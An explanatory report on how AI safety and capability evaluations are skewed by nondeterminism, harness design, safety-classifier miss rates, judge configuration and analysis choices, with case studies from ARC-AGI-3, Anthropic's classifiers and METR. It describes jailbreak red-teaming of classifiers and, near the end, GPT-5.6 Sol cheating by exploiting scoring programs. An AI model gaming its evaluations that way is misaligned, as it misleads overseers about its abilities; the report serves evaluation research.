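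*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In one example, the two most likely next words in one run were "know" (49.75%) and "have" (43.91%). In another run, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model picked a different word and the rest of the answer changed.

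One model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 combinations when it ran with 16-bit numbers, which are common because they save memory. The contest has only 30 questions, so 9.15 points is fewer than three questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. The variation nearly disappeared with more precise 32-bit numbers. Yuan and colleagues recommend either using 32-bit calculations or running the test several times and reporting the average with error bars.

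*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding hardly changes probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significantly changes those between 0.2 and 0.8. Clear refusals in a safety test are therefore probably stable, but requests that the assistant refuses about half the time may get a different answer when the test is run again.

Agents take many steps, so small differences have more chances to grow. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run used, and they still varied at temperature zero. This variation favours neither safer nor more dangerous results, but a company that runs a test three times and publishes only the lowest rate of harmful answers makes its assistant look safer than it is.

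### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the benchmark's developer, ARC Prize, published scores from two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

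The harnesses differ in what information they carry forward. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two best scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap is almost as large when both harnesses use the highest level, with the model scoring 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", the model still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter.

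OpenAI had complained about the memory settings two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older messages instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a large gap in the same direction in its own tests of Astra.

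Comparing scores from different harnesses can greatly exaggerate progress. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

### Would a standard harness solve the problem?

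If every model is tested in the same harness, differences in harness can't explain why one scored higher than another. ARC Prize keeps its Standard harness for this reason. But a standard harness can suit some models better than others, making those it suits badly look less capable than they are. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so they perform worse in a harness that deletes it. Other companies' models are affected too. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3 in a harness built by Nvidia, after previously scoring 30.2%.

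A general-purpose scaffold doesn't always reduce a model's performance, though. METR (2026) compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. It first had to fix several faults that would have made the models look less capable. For example, it retried requests that timed out and rescored correct answers that the scoring code had rejected because of spaces or line breaks.

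METR then resampled its data to estimate how often Claude Code and Codex would outperform its own scaffolds. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, which is about even. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe, METR's more complex scaffold, in only 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget hardly changed its result. METR used a different scaffold for each model, and its preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

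An evaluator who chooses a scaffold for each model could keep adjusting it until the score looks right. METR limits this risk by choosing and adjusting the scaffold on a small set of development tasks, then measuring the model on a separate, larger set, with six runs per task. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, much longer than using a standard harness.

The best harness depends on the claim. To compare models, a company can use a standard harness. To support its claim about harmful requests, it should test the assistant with the same instructions, limits and tools as the product. To claim that a model can't do something dangerous, it should use the most effective harness an attacker could realistically build.

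OpenAI investigated the ARC-AGI-3 harness because a low score made its model look bad. Hacking tests need particular scrutiny because a low score on them makes a model look safe, which gives the developer much less reason to search for a setting that is holding the model back. An outside evaluator should therefore be free to change the harness and try to raise the score before anyone treats a low score as evidence of safety.

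## Safety classifiers in the deployed system

Most users of a commercial assistant use a product that combines the model with safety classifiers, thresholds at which the classifiers block a conversation, and rules about what each account may do. A company can change the classifiers, thresholds or rules without changing the model, so a test of the product can go out of date while a test of the model remains valid.

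Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products with the same weights. Fable 5.1 is open to the public, and its classifiers block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. In one hacking test, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit for a flaw in the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic ran the test with the safeguards off, so the result measures the shared model's ability and gives the public little information about Fable 5.1. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 passes flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

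Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 is about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8, because the safety classifiers fired consistently across its hacking tests. If Anthropic loosened those classifiers, this conclusion would lose its support even if the model's weights stayed the same.

Outsiders usually can't tell which configuration a published result covers. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of seven model developers and six hosting firms. None of the 13 published enough to connect a safety evaluation to the system customers were using.

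### The system-level formula

When a classifier stands between a model and its users, the rate of harmful help is the product of two rates:

harmful output delivered = P(model complies) × P(classifier misses, given that the model complied)

The first is the share of harmful requests that the model helps with when the classifier is off. The second, the miss rate, is the share of those cases that the classifier would let through.

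Suppose a model complies with 50 of 1,000 harmful requests and the classifier misses five of those 50 responses. The product then delivers harmful help for five of the 1,000 requests (0.5%). If a revised classifier misses ten of the 50, the rate doubles to 1.0%, even though the model refuses as often as before.

The assistant's 1.1% came from a test with the classifier switched on, which measures only the model's compliance rate multiplied by the classifier's miss rate. The model might comply with 2.2% of requests and the classifier miss half of those cases, or the model might comply with 11% and the classifier miss a tenth. If the company loosened the classifier and its miss rate rose by ten percentage points, the combined rate would rise to 1.3% in the first case and 2.2% in the second, where the claim of "fewer than 2%" would no longer hold. The company should therefore measure the two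 rates separately.

The formula is incomplete for a product like Fable 5.1, where a second model answers the blocked requests. Any harmful answers from that model also reach the user, so they have to be counted.

### Why the miss rate must come from this model's outputs

A classifier's miss rate, like a judge's error rates, depends on which model's answers it reads, so a company can't take the rate from a published test. One reason is that the same requests can get past both the model and the classifier. Suppose the model helps with 50 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the classifier misses 100 of the 1,000, or 10%. If the two failed independently, users would be expected to get harmful help with 0.5% of the requests. But if 20 of the classifier's misses are among the 50 requests the model helps with, the classifier misses 40% of the harmful answers, and users get harmful help with 2.0% of the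 requests.

Published miss rates also vary widely with the text being classified. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested the first three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's openly available safety classifier, on several sets of labelled answers. The table gives the share of harmful answers each version missed and, in brackets, the share of harmless answers it wrongly flagged.

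| Version | HarmBench | BeaverTails | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 47.0% (12.9%) | 46.2% (8.5%) | 67.3% (0.8%) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 21.5% (19.3%) | 39.1% (7.9%) | 41.5% (3.1%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.7% (35.3%) | 46.0% (4.0%) | 35.6% (3.5%) |

For a model that complies with 5% of harmful requests, Llama Guard 3 would reduce the share that get a harmful answer to 0.2% if the answers resembled those in HarmBench, but only to 2.3% if they resembled those in BeaverTails. Some of this gap may come from the labels, since the datasets define harm differently. But a company has the same problem when its own definition of harm differs from the published test's.

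### Two families of classifiers

Llama Guard's history shows why each new version of a safety classifier needs its own test. Between versions 2 and 3, it became more lenient on BeaverTails but much stricter on HarmBench, where it caught more harm and raised more false alarms. If a company's harmful answers resembled those in BeaverTails, installing the update would have raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.96% to 2.3%, above its 2% limit.

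Each version of Llama Guard also uses a different underlying model. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Meta built the first on Llama 2 and the third on Llama 3.1. *Llama Guard* (2023) reports that the first version scored about 0.95 out of 1 on Meta's own test set but 0.626 on ToxicChat. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that version 3 reduced policy violations by an average of 65% across Meta's benchmarks. Version 4 may be slightly worse than version 3. *RealGuard* (2026), which presents a rival classifier, gives it 65.5 points for requests and 64.4 for answers on a combined measure of misses and false alarms, compared with 68.8 and 65.1 for version 3.

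Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a constitution, a written list of what is and isn't allowed. The first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, which implies that it missed about 5% of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded. It also refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries and raised computing costs by 23.7%.

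The successor classifiers read the answer together with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems. Paid testers tried to obtain answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper defines a "high-risk vulnerability" as an attack that got the system to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

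| System | Model it guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Production traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, cheap then expensive | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
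| Two stages, starting with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The reduction in computation is beyond doubt, but the gain in protection is less certain because it rests on very few discovered vulnerabilities. One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 28 per million, which is higher than the 19 per million measured for the oldest system. The guarded model, some of the questions and the testers' rewards also changed between tests. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change of model matters little, because earlier work found that resistance to attack depends mostly on the classifier.

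The improvement in the refusal rate depends on the starting point. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the original 2025 system to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% in the table, which is for a version of the older design that Anthropic had rebuilt and retuned.

The last system begins with a probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). A probe trained on Sonnet 4.5 can't simply be reused on another model, so Anthropic has to train a new one when it changes the model. That may change both rates in the formula at the same time.

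### How fewer wrongful blocks can weaken old evidence

In June, the company behind the assistant loosened its classifier because users complained about blocked homework questions. The simplest way to do this is to raise the threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks an exchange. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the company raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7. Out of 100,000 ordinary harmless requests, the classifier now blocks 100 instead of 400, and the complaints stop. But it also misses more harmful answers, which users are unlikely to complain about. Of the 50 harmful answers in the earlier example, 45 scored above 0.5 but only 40 score above 0.7, so the miss rate doubles from 10% to 20%.

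Anthropic has made several such adjustments to Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, since releasing it on 9 June 2026. It launched the model with an unusually large "safety margin", meaning the classifiers deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, a reporter who asked "What is protein?" was moved to a weaker model, but got a normal answer to the same question days later.

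On 30 June, Anthropic made its cybersecurity safeguards stricter. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) announced a retrained classifier that blocks one reported bypass technique in over 99% of cases but also wrongly blocks more requests during routine coding. The 99% figure covers only that technique and does not measure the classifier's overall catch rate.

In August, Anthropic relaxed the biology safeguards by rewriting the classifier's constitution and retraining the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model for biology questions. A better classifier can reduce wrongful blocks without missing more harm, and Anthropic checked that this one would still generally flag harmful and dual-use research content. But Anthropic published no miss rate, and a classifier that misses twice as much harmful content could also produce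 an 85% drop.

Such changes also make older descriptions ambiguous. Anthropic says in its September card that Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, but Fable 5 had by then run with at least two biology classifiers.

### Does the classifier follow a rewritten harm policy?

Some classifiers read the harm policy as part of their instructions, so a company can rewrite the policy without retraining the classifier. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard for this use, according to its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. The method is fast, but it works only if the classifier's verdicts change when the policy does.

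Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested this on 13 models in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. Ten were general-purpose models, and three were specialised safety models: gpt-oss-safeguard, Llama Guard 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard. One of the datasets had 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. Human annotators had labelled each prompt with the type and severity of any harm, so the researchers could work out the right verdict under any definition of harm.

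Researchers first removed the safety definition from the instructions, and the models' accuracy hardly changed. They then tried two altered definitions, one that made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe, and another that made even neutral information about a sensitive topic unsafe. The models should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but on average they changed about 5%.

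When Alloula and colleagues asked for the same sorting into "class 1" and "class 2", without mentioning safety, the models followed the altered definitions more than twice as well, so their earlier errors were not simply a failure to understand the instructions. Most models also did very well with an absurd policy that classed only ball sports as unsafe, although Llama Guard and Nemotron did poorly, and the Claude models got some of the truly harmful items wrong. The most likely explanation is that safety training gives a model a fixed idea of what is harmful, which a new definition only partly overrides.

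The study covers three altered policies, and its averages combine very different results from different models, but it still gives the company a reason to check whether its classifier follows policy changes. If the company adds a rule that fraud templates "for staff training" count as harmful, the classifier may still let through the answer to request 417, which the new rule should block. Calling the categories 1 and 2 might help, but Alloula and colleagues warn that a more adaptable judge is also easier to mislead with wrong information. Retraining on examples of the new policy, as Anthropic did for biology, is slower but doesn't depend on the model applying a new definition correctly.

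### Changes in coverage and cheaper replacements

A classifier's average miss rate can hide a group of users whose harmful requests it mostly misses. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are in English, and the classifier misses 10% of those but all of the harmful requests in other languages. Its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100% = 19%. If the assistant gains users in those other languages, the overall rate rises even if the classifier doesn't change. Meta reports Llama Guard 3's effect on violations and wrongful refusals separately for each language, which helps customers notice languages it handles poorly.

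Coverage also varies by topic, type of content and account. Meta lets customers choose which kinds of harm Llama Guard 3 checks for. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024) extended the classifier to images, where it was less reliable on users' prompts than on the model's answers. Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for security flaws, which Fable 5 blocked, but it still blocks the same search in compiled programs. An old test that counted source-code searches as harmful would report Anthropic's intentional change as a failure.

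Companies also replace classifiers to save money. Meta offers a version of Llama Guard 3 that stores its weights with fewer digits and is over 40% smaller. Because of the rounding effects described earlier, evaluators need to measure the smaller version's miss rate separately.

A two-stage system saves more computation, but the second stage checks only what the first passes on. If the first stage passes on 95% of harmful answers and the second catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5% of harmful answers. In Anthropic's newest system, the probe passes about 5.5% of all traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier, which never checks the rest.

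### When one classifier filters the product and grades the test

The company may also use its existing safety classifier as the judge, especially if the classifier is good. If the model gives 50 harmful answers out of 1,000 and the classifier misses ten of them, those ten reach the user. The test then sends them to the same classifier, which scores them as harmless for the same reason it let them through. The measured rate of harmful answers reaching the user is 0%, while the true rate is 1.0%. The measured rate would still be 0% if the classifier missed 40 of the 50.

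With a different threshold or different grading instructions, the classifier might catch some of what it missed before, but it would still share most of its blind spots with the filter. A classifier with a different name isn't necessarily independent either. Nvidia's Aegis-Guard, for example, is a retrained Llama Guard, so it is a poor choice for grading a product that Llama Guard protects.

A weaker form of the problem arises when a classifier selects the test items. For one test of Fable 5.1, Anthropic used a language model to grade real conversations that its monitoring probes had selected. The grader may have been independent, but the test couldn't include harmful conversations that the probes had missed.

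The company should have people read a random sample of the answers that the filter let through. For the rest, it should choose a judge that works differently from the filter. Cunningham and colleagues found that two external classifiers tended to agree more closely with each other than an external classifier did with a probe, even though all had similar training data. In their own tests, they scored the answers against detailed checklists that language models had written for each question, and did not use the filter's verdict.

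### What to retest after a revision

How much the company has to repeat depends on the revision.

| Revision | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Miss rate on stored harmful answers and new attacks, and wrongful blocks on ordinary traffic |
| Moved threshold | Recount the stored scores against the new limit, then try new attacks |
| Rewritten harm policy | Have people relabel the test items first, then measure both rates in the formula again |
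| Changed coverage | Both rates for each language, topic or user group affected |
| Cheaper replacement | Run both classifiers on the same answers and have people read those where they disagree |
| New model behind the same classifier | Both rates, and any probe that reads the model's activations |

Most of this takes little work if the company has stored the model's answers from a run without the classifier, along with the classifier's score for each. Getting enough harmful answers is harder. If the classifier misses five out of 50 harmful answers, the result is compatible with a true miss rate from about 3% to 22%. A version of the model without safety training would supply more harmful answers, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving such versions to government testers. But the classifier may catch these answers more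 easily than the half-refusals that a trained assistant produces, so the company should also check the miss rate on the finished model.

Stored answers can't show how attackers will adapt to the new classifier. Finding out requires people or automated attackers to attack the current product, which is slow. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on Anthropic's newest system, whereas Anthropic had its new cybersecurity classifier ready 18 days after the US government restricted Fable 5 over the reported bypass. A developer that waited for full testing before every repair would leave known vulnerabilities unfixed for weeks.

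A reasonable compromise is to release changes that only block more immediately and test them afterwards, but hold back changes that block less until someone has measured the new miss rate. Lowering the blocking threshold only blocks more. Retraining a classifier rarely does, since it can make the classifier stricter on some text and more lenient on other text, as happened with Llama Guard 3. A retrained classifier should at least be run on the stored answers before release, which takes minutes.

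Developers also need to update their published evidence when safeguards change. OpenAI lists dated addenda to its system cards on its *Deployment safety* page. Anthropic edited the Fable 5 card after changing one safeguard. According to the change log reproduced in a copy of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the company removed a footnote about the earlier version because it was no longer relevant. Dated addenda are better because an auditor reviewing a decision from June needs to know how the product behaved in June.

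## Analysis choices and multiverse analysis

Two analysts can report very different rates from the same stored answers. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) scored the same capability test outputs with three different rules for finding the final answer, and the score ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. The company behind the assistant makes similar choices when it decides which scores count as harmful and how to handle replies it can't read. Multiverse analysis recomputes a result under every reasonable combination of such choices to show whether the conclusion depends on them.

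### How multiverse analysis began

Multiverse analysis comes from psychology. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) applied it to a study that had reported that fertility makes single women less religious and women in relationships more religious. The study's first experiment, with 275 women, gave a p-value of 0.012, below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

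To get that number, the original researchers had to decide which days of the menstrual cycle to count as fertile, whom to exclude, and whether to count a woman who is "dating or involved with only one partner" as single. Steegen and colleagues checked the alternatives in four steps.

1. They listed the defensible options for each choice, where possible from the original researchers' other papers. Five choices with 5, 2, 3, 3 and 2 options gave 180 combinations.
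2. They removed combinations that contradict themselves. For example, an analyst who excludes women by the cycle length they report shouldn't predict their next period from a different, computed length. This left 120.
3. They ran the same statistical test on all 120 versions of the data.
4. They counted the significant results and looked for the choices that moved them.

Only 7 of the 120 results were significant, and the published one was among them. In a second experiment with 502 women, 88 of 210 combinations (42%) gave significant results, and the results depended heavily on how the analyst classified women who were dating. Steegen and colleagues advise reserving judgement in such a case and then "deflating" the multiverse, which means removing the ambiguity behind it. A clearer question about relationships would have cut the 120 combinations to 40.

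Registering the analysis in advance stops researchers from choosing a method because they like its result. It doesn't replace a multiverse analysis, because they still see the result of only one method.

*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes a closely related method, the specification curve, in which the analyst sorts all the estimates into a curve and shows the choices behind each one. If nearly all the estimates at one end share an option, that option probably matters.

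### The assistant's claim under 24 pipelines

The company can do the same with its 1,000 stored answers. All the results in this example are invented. It considers four choices:

- **Judge:** the rented judge (A) or one of two others (B and C), all scoring from 1 to 5.
- **Threshold:** scores of 4 and above count as harmful, or scores of 3 and above.
- **Parser:** a strict parser accepts a judge's reply only in the exact format and records anything else as harmless, while a tolerant one looks for the score anywhere in the reply.
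- **Partial refusals:** the company keeps the judge's score, or counts as harmful every answer that human readers marked as a refusal followed by usable help, such as the answer to request 417.

This gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 pipelines. If judge C answered only yes or no, the threshold would not affect its verdicts, and the company would remove four duplicate pipelines. The analysis needs 3,000 verdicts, 1,000 from each judge, because the other choices only change how the company interprets and counts them.

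The table gives the number of harmful answers out of 1,000.

| Judge and parser | 4 and above, score kept | 4 and above, partial refusals harmful | 3 and above, score kept | 3 and above, partial refusals harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strict | 11 | 19 | 18 | 22 |
| A, tolerant | 12 | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| B, strict | 8 | 16 | 14 | 18 |
| B, tolerant | 9 | 17 | 15 | 19 |
| C, strict | 13 | 21 | 22 | 26 |
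| C, tolerant | 15 | 23 | 24 | 28 |

The published 1.1% is in the top left corner. Across the 24 pipelines, the rate ranges from 0.8% to 2.8%, and it is below 2% in 15 of them. If the company also wants the whole 95% confidence interval to be below 2%, there can be at most 11 harmful answers, and only three pipelines meet that limit.

The next table shows which choices matter most.

| Choice | Pipelines with a rate below 2% |
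|---|---|
| Judge | A: 5 of 8; B: 8 of 8; C: 2 of 8 |
| Partial refusals | Score kept: 10 of 12; counted as harmful: 5 of 12 |
| Threshold | 4 and above: 9 of 12; 3 and above: 6 of 12 |
| Parser | Strict: 8 of 12; tolerant: 7 of 12 |

The parser hardly matters, so the company should focus on the judges and the partial refusals. Suppose it compares the judges with human labels, finds that judge B misses half of the harmful answers, and drops B. The claim now holds in 7 of the remaining 16 pipelines.

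How to score partial refusals depends on what the company is promising, so more data can't settle it. The claim holds in only one of the eight remaining pipelines if a usable scam message counts as harmful help even after a polite refusal, and in six if it doesn't.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that researchers often report attack success rates without defining the quantity each rate estimates. Here, the two rules for partial refusals lead to estimates of different quantities. The average across all 24 pipelines is 1.8%, which looks reassuring but combines estimates of both quantities.

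### Results from real safety tests

Xinran Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, studied the wording of the judge's instructions, a choice missing from the 24 pipelines. Six models each answered 400 HarmBench requests once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the answers under 12 sets of instructions that all used the same definition of harm. Six of the sets asked it to check each claim in an answer separately, and the other six asked for one overall verdict. The last column below applies the assistant's 2% limit to Zhang's figures.

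| Model tested | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Instructions giving a rate below 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 0 of 12 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 0 of 12 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 0 of 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 0 of 12 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 7 of 12 |

DeepSeek's rate varied most, by 24.2 percentage points, but it would fail a 2% limit under any of the instructions. MiniMax's rate varied by only 4.2 points, but whether it passes depends on which instructions the tester wrote. A multiverse analysis should therefore report how many results fail the limit as well as how much the results vary.

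MiniMax's rate stayed below 2% with all six overall-verdict instructions, but with only one of the six that checked each claim. For the other five models, the overall-verdict instructions gave higher rates on average than the claim-by-claim ones. A company therefore can't tell from other models' results which type of instruction will be stricter for its own model.

Small differences in wording mattered more than the type of instruction. Across three versions of the same type, DeepSeek's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 33.3%. Much of the disagreement concerned requests for copyrighted text, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which instructions are most accurate.

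Partial refusals are a common source of disagreement in real tests too. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared two judges and found a correlation of 0.990 between their measurements of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. The judges disagreed mostly about answers with partial disclaimers, indirect help or an opening safety warning.

Analysts also need a rule for missing verdicts. The judge in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* refused to score two of six safety prompts, regardless of the model's answers. The average therefore covered only four prompts, and the original report didn't mention this. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none with the same prompts.

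A judge is probably more likely to decline to score the most disturbing answers, so leaving out unscored answers can make a model look safer. *JudgeSense* also reports worst-case bounds, which show how far the missing verdicts could move the result. If the assistant's judge flagged 11 answers and declined to score 15, the rate would be 1.1% if all 15 were counted as harmless and 2.6% if all 15 were counted as harmful.

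Gringras used specification curves in his study of scaffolds. He listed 29 analysis choices in advance. His main curve had 18 specifications and varied three of these choices: which benchmarks to include, which models to include, and how to score unreadable answers. A broader, exploratory curve varied nine choices and had 384 specifications.

Map-reduce, the scaffold that splits a question into parts, had a significant effect in all 18 specifications of the main curve, but the size of the effect depended on the scoring rule. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 14.7 points on the multiple-choice tests when Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe, and 10.7 points when those answers were left out.

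The multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, had a less stable effect. It slightly lowered safety in the main analysis, but 74.2% of the exploratory specifications showed a significant improvement. The exploratory curve covered five models instead of six, which may explain part of the reversal. A reader who saw only one analysis would be too confident about the direction of the effect.

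### METR's correction of March 2026

Analysis choices also affect capability results that developers use to decide on safeguards. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR examines how it calculates its time horizons, including a mistake it had just corrected.

METR runs each AI agent on about 230 tasks and then fits a logistic curve, which relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task:

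p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the formula gives a 50% chance of success. The slope β determines how quickly the predicted success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours, for example, the predicted success rate on a one-hour task is 82% with β = 0.6 and 92% with β = 1.

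METR's software fits h and β to the agent's successes and failures. Until 3 March 2026, it also subtracted a penalty proportional to β², which made every curve a little too flat. A strong model succeeds at most of the available tasks, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty made its time horizon too long. It tended to make weak models' time horizons too short. Removing the penalty's influence lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%.

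The corrected curve can still give odd results. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there can flatten the whole curve. To show this, METR edited Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The edited results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

METR then tried 11 other ways to fit the data. One gave all models the same slope, one capped the chance of success at 99.5%, and one averaged the success rates of tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave 50% time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. The 80% time horizons, the task lengths at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, differed by a factor of about two.

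METR tested each curve by repeatedly hiding a family of similar tasks and measuring how well the curve predicted the hidden results. The curve with a shared slope predicted best, although several others, including METR's current one, came close.

The table gives METR's estimates of how much each change would affect the 50% time horizon.

| Change | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
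| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for other models |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correction for errors in the estimated task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Different selection of tasks | Often a factor of two in either direction |

When METR left out the public tasks, which are about 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. If stronger safeguards were required above ten hours, the model would need them only if the public tasks were counted.

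The fall came almost entirely from a few public tasks about optimising machine-learning code, which Opus 4.6 does unusually well. METR suspects that this strength explains the fall, even though it looks like a sign of contamination. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised these. METR takes the fall as an illustration of how much a few tasks can affect a result.

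METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any analysis choice. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the curve for the strongest models. Most of the alternative analyses stay within METR's published confidence intervals, which already allow for a different selection of tasks. But several lower the estimate, and their effects can add up. With only private tasks and a correction for errors in task lengths, METR's usual curve gives Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes.

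METR makes some analysis choices before fitting the curve. In a separate post for METR, a main author of its time-horizon paper explains that METR combines several people's times on a task using the geometric mean. The ordinary average would make the times about 25% longer. He had no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true time horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and he thinks the long-run trend is more reliable than the figure for any one model.

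### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, compared with a factor of 1.5 between curves for Opus 4.6.

Cheating here means getting a passing score without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people review those runs before METR settles the scores. But the reviewers still need a rule for how to treat the runs they agree were cheating.

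Each obvious rule for scoring runs in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures lowers the estimate and may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes raises the estimate by crediting the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out usually gives an estimate in between, but if the model cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve, the remaining tasks are easier than the full set and the estimate is too high.

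Reporting only the lowest figure would be risky for a claim about dangerous capabilities, because a model that can find a way around a scoring program has shown a skill that could matter in a real attack. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the two higher figures are better read as beyond the range of the test than as precise estimates.

### The limits of multiverse analysis

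The result of a multiverse analysis depends on which choices the analyst includes. If the company dropped the pipelines that use judge C from its 24, it could report that the claim holds in 13 of the remaining 16. If it dropped those that use judge B instead, the claim would hold in only 7 of 16. It could also make the analysis look more thorough without testing anything new by adding several parsers that make almost no difference.

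Even a careful analyst has to leave out some analysis choices. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) tested language models under 26 combinations of prompt template, answer order and scoring method. It excluded a template that asks the model to restate its answer in words, because parser errors in matching free text to an option would have looked like real sensitivity to the harness. The reason is sensible, but including the template could have changed the measured spread. Gringras had planned roughly 1,000 to 2,000 specifications and ran 402. The company could publish its list before seeing any results and let an outside reviewer add to it.

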